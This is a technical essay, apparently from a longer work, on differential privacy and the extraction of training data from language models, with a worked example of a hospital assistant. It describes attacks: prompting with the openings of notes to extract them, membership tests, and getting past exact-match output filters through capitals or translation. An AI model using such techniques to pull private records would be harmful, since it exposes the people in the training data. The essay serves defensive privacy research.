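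*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the best possible reconstruction attacks on word-level sanitisers, with and without the surrounding context, so that operators can compare real attacks with a theoretical maximum. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tested four such sanitisers and found that having a language model rewrite the sanitised text sometimes helped an attacker and sometimes strengthened the protection, but always made the text more coherent. They recommend rewriting as a final step before release. If the rewriting model was trained on the original texts, that step could restore the private words.

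Even with a strong guarantee for whole documents, a synthetic corpus can also help an outsider extract training data. Suppose it reproduces the layout of the hospital's notes, with the same headings, abbreviations and opening phrase. Differential privacy allows this because thousands of notes share the layout and it depends on no single one. An outsider who reads the synthetic text learns how the notes begin, and can use those words as a prompt to extract real notes from a generator that trained on them.

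### Does web text count as public?

The theorems don't settle whether training data deserves protection, and Tang and colleagues treat all of it as public. In a 2024 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to a similar habit in private fine-tuning, where developers pretrain on web text without differential privacy and then describe the fine-tuned model as private. They argued that people's information may be on the web without their having chosen to put it there, and that a model may spread it well beyond its original audience. Calling such a model private could mislead people and erode trust in differential privacy. They also pointed out that the largest models are too big for most users to run, so using them means sending private data to someone else's servers.

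A hospital can honestly report ε_S if it states that the guarantee covers only its corpus. Sanitising the corpus helps its patients, and the hospital didn't collect the web text in the training data and can't remove it from a downloaded model. Anyone else can query the same model, so the hospital adds little to that exposure. This argument doesn't justify calling the whole assistant differentially private, and it doesn't apply to a hospital that trained the model on its own notes.

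Marek and colleagues side with the critics. They point out that pretraining data can itself be private, for example, when a company improves its models with users' conversations.

The Swiss rulings show that public texts can expose someone when they are combined. The court publishes a ruling without the defendant's name, and newspapers publish the name without the full ruling. Joining the two can expose someone whom the court meant to protect. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention at least 18 requests for a change of name in Switzerland after people had re-identified convicts. Whether text is public can also change over time, as in the case Pang and colleagues describe, but that doesn't change a model's weights.

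### Benchmarks that the model has already read

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also questioned whether the usual benchmarks measure how well these methods would do on sensitive data, since a public pretraining set may already contain much the same material. Tests of private retrieval have the same problem when the corpus is Wikipedia, as it was for Koga and colleagues.

A corpus the model already knows can also make a private method appear to use less privacy budget than it would on unfamiliar text. DPSparseVoteRAG uses budget only when the voters disagree with a run that sees no documents. In the question about *The Great Gatsby*, the word "novel" is supposed to come from the documents, but a model that remembers the book can produce it without them. If the voters agree with that run, the word uses no budget. In a hospital's corpus, the decisive word might be the name of the drug that worked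 for 40 similar patients, and if the model had never seen the records, DPSparseVoteRAG would have to use budget to produce it. The budget would then run out sooner than one would expect from the Wikipedia tests.

Overlap can also make privacy tests misleading. Many membership attacks check whether the system's answers reflect a document's contents. If the model learned those contents in pretraining, its answers are much the same whether or not the document is in the corpus, and the attack scores poorly. The operator could then credit the privacy mechanism for a low score that is partly due to overlap.

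The invented diseases of Medical Synth avoid this overlap, but the protection may not last, because developers can train on a benchmark once it is online. A simple check is to run each new generator without documents. A score well above zero would mean that the diseases are no longer new to the model.

Clean benchmarks are designed to exclude any overlap between the corpus and the training data, so they can't be used to test what happens when a hospital's notes are in both. Testing that would require fine-tuning the generator on some of the invented patients and leaving out the others, as in the joint audit.

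## What would bound extraction from the weights

The bounds on memorised text can be finite only if training has a finite ε_T, which ordinary training doesn't. The standard way to get one is to train with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which limits how far any one example can move the weights and masks that movement with noise.

### DP-SGD step by step

Training works with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the effect of a small change in that weight on the model's error for that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The private version, as Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe it, repeats these steps:

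1. Sample a batch. Each example joins independently with a small probability q.
2. Clip. Compute each example's gradient separately, and if it is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Update the weights with the noisy sum.

Removing Anna Verhulst's note changes the sum by at most C, whatever the note says, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. Sampling strengthens the protection, because her note sits out most steps and an attacker doesn't know which ones included it. If σ is well above 1, then after T steps the total is, up to a constant factor,

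ε ≈ q·√(T·ln(1/δ)) / σ.

Developers use software to compute the exact figure, which depends heavily on the accounting method. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gives an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 100 passes over the data, the general composition theorem gives ε = 9.34, while an accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss gives 1.26 for the same run.

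The differential privacy guarantee covers every noisy gradient used in training. Post-processing cannot weaken it, so it also covers the final weights and anything anyone does with them, including attacks run in private on a downloaded copy. Calculating the gradients separately takes extra computation, and the noise slows learning. The noise stays the same size however many gradients are summed, so developers compensate with very large batches.

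### From ε to the chance of extraction

Suppose Anna's note contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else in the training set. If the developer had left her note out, an attacker with one guess would be right with probability p = 10⁻⁹. With the note in the training set, the limit that Che and colleagues proved for private training applies:

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε·p + δ.

It follows from applying the definition to each possible number in turn and averaging over them.

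The first term is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 2 and about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 8. The second term is larger than both when δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice in experiments. The bound is then about 10⁻⁵ at either ε, so lowering ε from 8 to 2 barely reduces it unless δ falls too.

If the attacker can check a thousand candidates, p is a thousand times larger, and the bound at ε = 2 rises to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ plus δ.

### What copies do to the bound

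That bound assumes that removing one record removes the secret. Suppose instead that the unit of privacy is the note, and a doctor pastes the paragraph containing the number into 50 follow-up notes. Removing the secret then means removing 50 records. At ε = 2 per note, group privacy gives ε = 100, and e^100·p is about 10³⁴. A bound on a probability is uninformative once it exceeds 1, which happens here at the eleventh copy. With ten copies, the bound is about 49%, before adding δ.

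Che and colleagues worked out exactly how much k copies of a paragraph can raise any score between 0 and 1 under pure ε-differential privacy. For even k, the answer is 1 − e^(−kε/2), and a noisy count of the copies reaches it. So with 50 copies at ε = 2, a mechanism that satisfies the definition can reveal almost perfectly whether the paragraph was in the data. DP-SGD may reveal much less in practice, but the ε for a single note doesn't guarantee that.

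The hospital can fix this by making the person the unit of privacy. It would have to find all of Anna's notes and clip their combined gradient to length C, so that 50 copies count for no more than one.

Another approach is to limit how often each secret appears. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of secrets and sets a limit for each, such as letting an attacker's chance of recovering it rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to at most 10⁻³. An optimisation program then gives each example a sampling weight so that no secret appears too often to meet its limit, and these weights determine how much noise is needed. In a test on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, the secrets were 100,000 uncommon words that each appeared roughly 50 to 100 times. Compared with weighting all abstracts equally, the method cut the necessary noise by a factor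 of about eight and the model's test error by about 7.5%.

Their definition does not protect membership, so an attacker may learn that a secret exists but not what it is. They intend it for a company that trains on its own code, in contrast to a hospital, where the people at risk are not the ones training the model.

### Tighter bounds on reconstruction

The formula e^ε·p + δ is useless for secrets that are easy to guess. If p is 0.1 and ε is 4, it gives more than 5. The other half of the definition, which limits how unlikely a wrong guess can become, gives

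1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − p),

but that still allows a 98% chance of success.

In 2022 Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes proved a bound that uses more information about the mechanism than ε and δ. For a mechanism with zCDP parameter ρ, it comes to

exp(−(√ln(1/p) − √ρ)²),

as long as ρ is below ln(1/p). Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle then derived a still tighter bound directly from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps. They tested it on image classifiers, with an attacker who knew every other training image, saw all the noisy gradients and had a shortlist of ten images, one of which was the target.

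At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the attacker's success was about 35% when every batch contained nearly every image, and about 20% when each image was in 1% of the batches. The best attacks tested reached 32% and 15%. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and a bound based on ε alone allows up to 98%.

Two training runs with the same ε can therefore offer quite different protection against extraction, and both can be much safer than ε suggests. A developer who cares mainly about extraction can compute this bound from the training settings and may be able to add less noise. The bounds don't cover the case of 50 copies unless the developer also computes them for all 50 together.

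### Private pretraining

Google has trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, VaultGemma, from scratch this way. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model with a differential privacy guarantee for all its training. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its ordinary Gemma 2 27B. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues had worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and number of steps when training adds noise.

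The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training run took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of σ ≈ 0.61. If the run drew on all 13 trillion tokens, each sequence was used in about four steps on average. The noise in any one step is smaller than the largest contribution a sequence can make, so most of the privacy comes from the attacker not knowing which steps used the sequence.

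For a random nine-digit number in a single sequence, the bound on the probability of extraction is 7.5 in a billion. But Google's data mixture can include a document from the better sources up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Seven copies give ε = 14 and δ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which raises the bound to about 1 in 750. Documents from most sources were included fewer than three times. The bound rises in the same way if a document appears on several websites or runs over several sequences.

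Google also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 50 tokens of each of about 1 million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. VaultGemma reproduced none, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. With no matches in about a million samples, this attack's success rate on VaultGemma is very probably below 3 in a million. The test can't rule out a better attack or an unusually exposed document, but the theorem covers both, subject to the caveat about copies.

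The privacy protection greatly reduces the model's capability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a similar gap in factual accuracy. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On 231 science topics whose articles dated from after 2020, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, which Google also used for comparison, got 39.1% right without having seen any of those articles. On AI topics,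 VaultGemma got 43.2% right, clearly better than GPT-2 XL's 27.7% but still below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

A private model should fail to learn rare facts, because the noise is meant to mask any fact that appears in only one document. But the model still generates something where the missing fact would go. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more candidate words, and they suggest that some of that probability goes to false ones.

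The small GPT-2 model was trained on invented facts at various noise levels to test how often a fact must appear before the model learns it. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and DP-SGD does poorly with so little data, so these thresholds probably don't apply to a model trained with half a million sequences per batch. They are more relevant as a warning to a hospital with a modest number of notes.

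### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who use DP-SGD apply it only when fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on their own data, which takes far less computing than private pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this to a programming assistant trained on private code. Google now promotes private fine-tuning to businesses using the software behind VaultGemma. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) defines the goal as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

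The wording is precise because the theorem covers only that dataset. The pretrained weights come from ordinary training, so no guarantee limits what they reveal about the pretraining text, just as differentially private retrieval doesn't limit what the generator reveals about its training set. The VaultGemma paper warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

Marek and colleagues found that private fine-tuning leaves most memorised pretraining text in place. Ramesh and colleagues found the same for pretrained knowledge when they fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. At ε = 8 and ε = 16, the model's accuracy on topics from its pretraining data did not differ significantly from that of a model fine-tuned without noise.

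The model learned little from the new articles, however. On AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was pretrained, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter slightly below the model with no fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning looks like a poor way to teach a model facts, though it may still be a good way to teach a format or a style, which thousands of examples share.

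### Noise in the answers

An operator who keeps the weights secret can train the model as usual and randomise its answers. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) introduced this approach for single predictions. For text, this usually means taking a vote or an average among models trained on separate parts of the data. Private retrieval doesn't meet that condition, because its 50 voters are identical.

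PMixED, from Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, is a method of this kind. In their main experiments it works as follows:

1. Split the private text into 80 parts that don't overlap, and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each part.
2. For each token of an answer, choose each of the 80 models with probability 3%. On average two or three take part, and about 9% of the time none do, in which case the public model answers alone.
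3. Mix each chosen model's probabilities with the public model's, just enough to bring them within a set distance of each other.
4. Average the mixed probabilities and draw the next token.

As in DP-SynRAG, the random draw of the token replaces added noise. The limit on the distance from the public model keeps any one part of the data from changing the probabilities much. If the operator puts all of Anna's notes in the same part, the guarantee covers her and everyone else in that part together.

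Unlike a model trained with DP-SGD, the 80 models are not private themselves, so each generated token releases more information about the private data and the privacy losses add up. The total of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ covers 1,024 tokens, or about five answers of 200 tokens. An operator who expects more questions must set a smaller limit per token from the start, which pushes every answer closer to what the public model would produce.

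With 1,024 tokens, PMixED works reasonably well. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public model had a perplexity of 38.6 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better). Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 25.1, and PMixED lowered it to 32.0. PMixED also beat DP-SGD by about one point, even though the DP-SGD guarantee covered only single examples.

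PMixED's advantage shrinks as the number of tokens grows. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) found that PMixED preserved at most 56% of the gain from fine-tuning, and between 1% and 3% after a million tokens, or about 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each. Other methods also add more noise as the number of questions rises. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) analyses one in which the noise is proportional to the number of answers, and the guarantee weakens once users have received them all. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, cites that paper as evidence that private training is often the better choice when an operator expects many questions.

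Theory also suggests that no scheme will avoid the problem entirely. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves, for classification, that a system able to answer unlimited questions privately from its training set alone could be turned into a private learning algorithm that needs no more data than the system does. Such a system would therefore be at least as hard to build as a privately trained model. The paper's method gets around this by also learning from the questions, which then need protection too.

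Private prediction gives no guarantee against an attacker who holds the weights. In PMixED, one of the 80 models was trained on Anna's notes without any noise, and the attacker can run that model alone and prompt it with the opening words. Private prediction also doesn't protect the public model's pretraining text. All 80 models start from the public model, so they can all reproduce the same memorised passage, and mixing them with the public model doesn't prevent this.

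Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani propose a different guarantee that allows many more answers. They train 128 models on overlapping halves of the data and secretly designate one as the real model. All 128 vote on each token, and the system adds noise according to how much they disagree. After a million tokens, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the real model's half would be right at most 51.08% of the time. On WikiText-103, the method kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning.

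They then planted a secret in the data and made sure that models memorised it. The system still produced the secret, at essentially the same rate whether or not the real model had trained on it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which hides whether the real model trained on a given record, because each record was in the training data of half of the 128 models. Differential privacy compares the actual system with one in which none of the models saw the record. Its guarantee therefore limits extraction as well as membership inference, whereas the 51.08% gives no information about whether Anna's note will appear in an answer.

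### Measures that reduce extraction without a bound

Operators already use several cheaper measures, which help in practice but can't replace ε_T.

An output filter blocks answers that match the training text. It doesn't change the weights, so an attacker with a copy of the model can run the model without it. A user of the chatbot can often get past an exact-match filter by asking for the text in capitals or in another language. Che and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that such filters give a false sense of privacy.

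A filter can even weaken the privacy of a privately trained model. To recognise Anna's note, the filter must hold a copy of it, so the final step uses the protected data and the post-processing guarantee no longer applies. An attacker who has guessed the note can get the model to repeat the guess, for example by asking it to copy the text. A blocked answer confirms that the note was in the training set. The filter would never block the guess if the note had not been there, so no finite ε covers that release.

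Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. Models memorise repeated text much more readily, so this reduces extraction, but Che and colleagues describe the effect as only partial. A search for exact copies misses paraphrases, and a note that appears once can still end up in the weights. In the group bound, deduplication lowers k, the number of copies, but k·ε is still infinite if ε is. Deduplication is much more valuable with DP-SGD, where it can make a meaningless bound useful. Cutting 50 copies to one at ε = 2 brings the limit for the nine-digit number back to 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

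Small amounts of noise in training also reduce memorisation more than the theory can explain. Ganesh and colleagues pretrained Gemma 2-style models on educational web pages with far less noise than VaultGemma used, and the memorised share fell sharply with little loss of quality. At σ = 0.01 and above, most of what remained was text that any model could predict, such as "6789" after "12345". But at σ = 0.01, one example can shift the sum by a hundred times the noise, so the formal ε would be very large. A developer might reasonably choose so little noise for text that isn't sensitive, but the evidence covers only one attack, which used fixed prefixes and greedy decoding.

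Unlearning is meant to remove particular text from a finished model, usually through further training that makes the model worse at predicting that text. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public data restored the supposedly forgotten text in models that had passed unlearning tests. Similarly, Liu and Mireshghallah recovered memorised books from commercial models by fine-tuning them on other texts.

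It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A common check measures how well the model predicts the note. Che and colleagues' model with a trigger phrase passes this check but still recites the note. They also construct a model that fails the check even though an attacker can learn almost nothing from it. At every position in the note, this model gives equal probability to the true token and a decoy, so a 30-token note has about a billion equally likely versions. The check still indicates strong memorisation because the true token always has a probability of one half. Both models are artificial, but when Che and colleagues planted leaks in language models by fine-tuning, no audit in their collection caught every leak.

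Retraining from scratch without Anna's note removes its influence completely, but it helps only the people who ask. The developer also can't recall copies of the old weights that others have already downloaded.

### A budget for the hospital assistant

If the hospital wants a guarantee that covers both the generator and the documents, it could use VaultGemma as the generator and DP-SynRAG to turn its notes into a synthetic corpus. VaultGemma would also have to write the synthetic texts, because an ordinary model could insert text memorised from its training data. Before creating the corpus, the hospital would combine each patient's notes into one short document, so that the patient is the unit of privacy for the corpus.

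VaultGemma contributes ε = 2 for each training sequence, and we assume ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the corpus. The table gives the bound for a secret with p = 10⁻⁹ that appears once in each dataset the system uses. The third row adds private fine-tuning on the notes, with each person as the unit of privacy and the same ε and δ as the corpus.

| System | Total ε | Chance of extraction, at most |
|---|---|---|
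| VaultGemma with no documents | 2 | 7.5 in a billion |
| VaultGemma and the synthetic corpus | 10 | 23 in a million |
| The same, with private fine-tuning on the notes | 18 | 6.6% |
| An ordinary model and the synthetic corpus | No limit | No limit |

Fine-tuning multiplies the bound by about 3,000, and the GPT-J results suggest that at ε = 8 the model would learn few facts from the notes. The hospital would do better to skip fine-tuning and use the whole privacy budget for the corpus.

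The corpus budget in the table is stricter than the one Mori and colleagues used. Their ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻³ corresponds to ρ = 2.20, while the table's ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.91. Each document has less influence under the table's budget, so more documents must support a word before it is likely to be output. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a word needed about 53 documents for an even chance of being output. Under the stricter budget it would need about 82, each from a different patient.

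Rebuilding the corpus once with the same settings to include new notes raises the total ε to almost 14 and the bound on extraction from 23 in a million to about one in a thousand. The hospital could instead plan for twelve monthly builds and divide the same ρ among them, but a word would then need to appear in the notes of about 280 patients.

The generator would also be weak. VaultGemma handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. That is enough for a question and ten synthetic texts of 70 tokens each, but far too little for the 50,000 characters of notes that the Saint-Luc assistant can put in a prompt. Its low scores on trivia matter less if the documents supply the facts. Nobody has published a test of how well it answers from retrieved text, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the effect of private retrieval on false claims to future work.

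The discussion so far assumes a secret that an attacker would guess one time in a billion, but a diagnosis is much easier to guess. If the attacker starts with a 1% chance of naming Anna's, the corpus guarantee of ε = 8 by itself rules out almost nothing. The tighter bound, with ρ = 0.91, limits the chance to about 24% if her diagnosis is only in the corpus. If it is also in one sequence of VaultGemma's training text, the limit rises to about 90%. Lowering the 24% limit to 5% would require ρ ≈ 0.17, or ε ≈ 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and the assistant could then be expected to mention a fact only if about 190 patients shared it.
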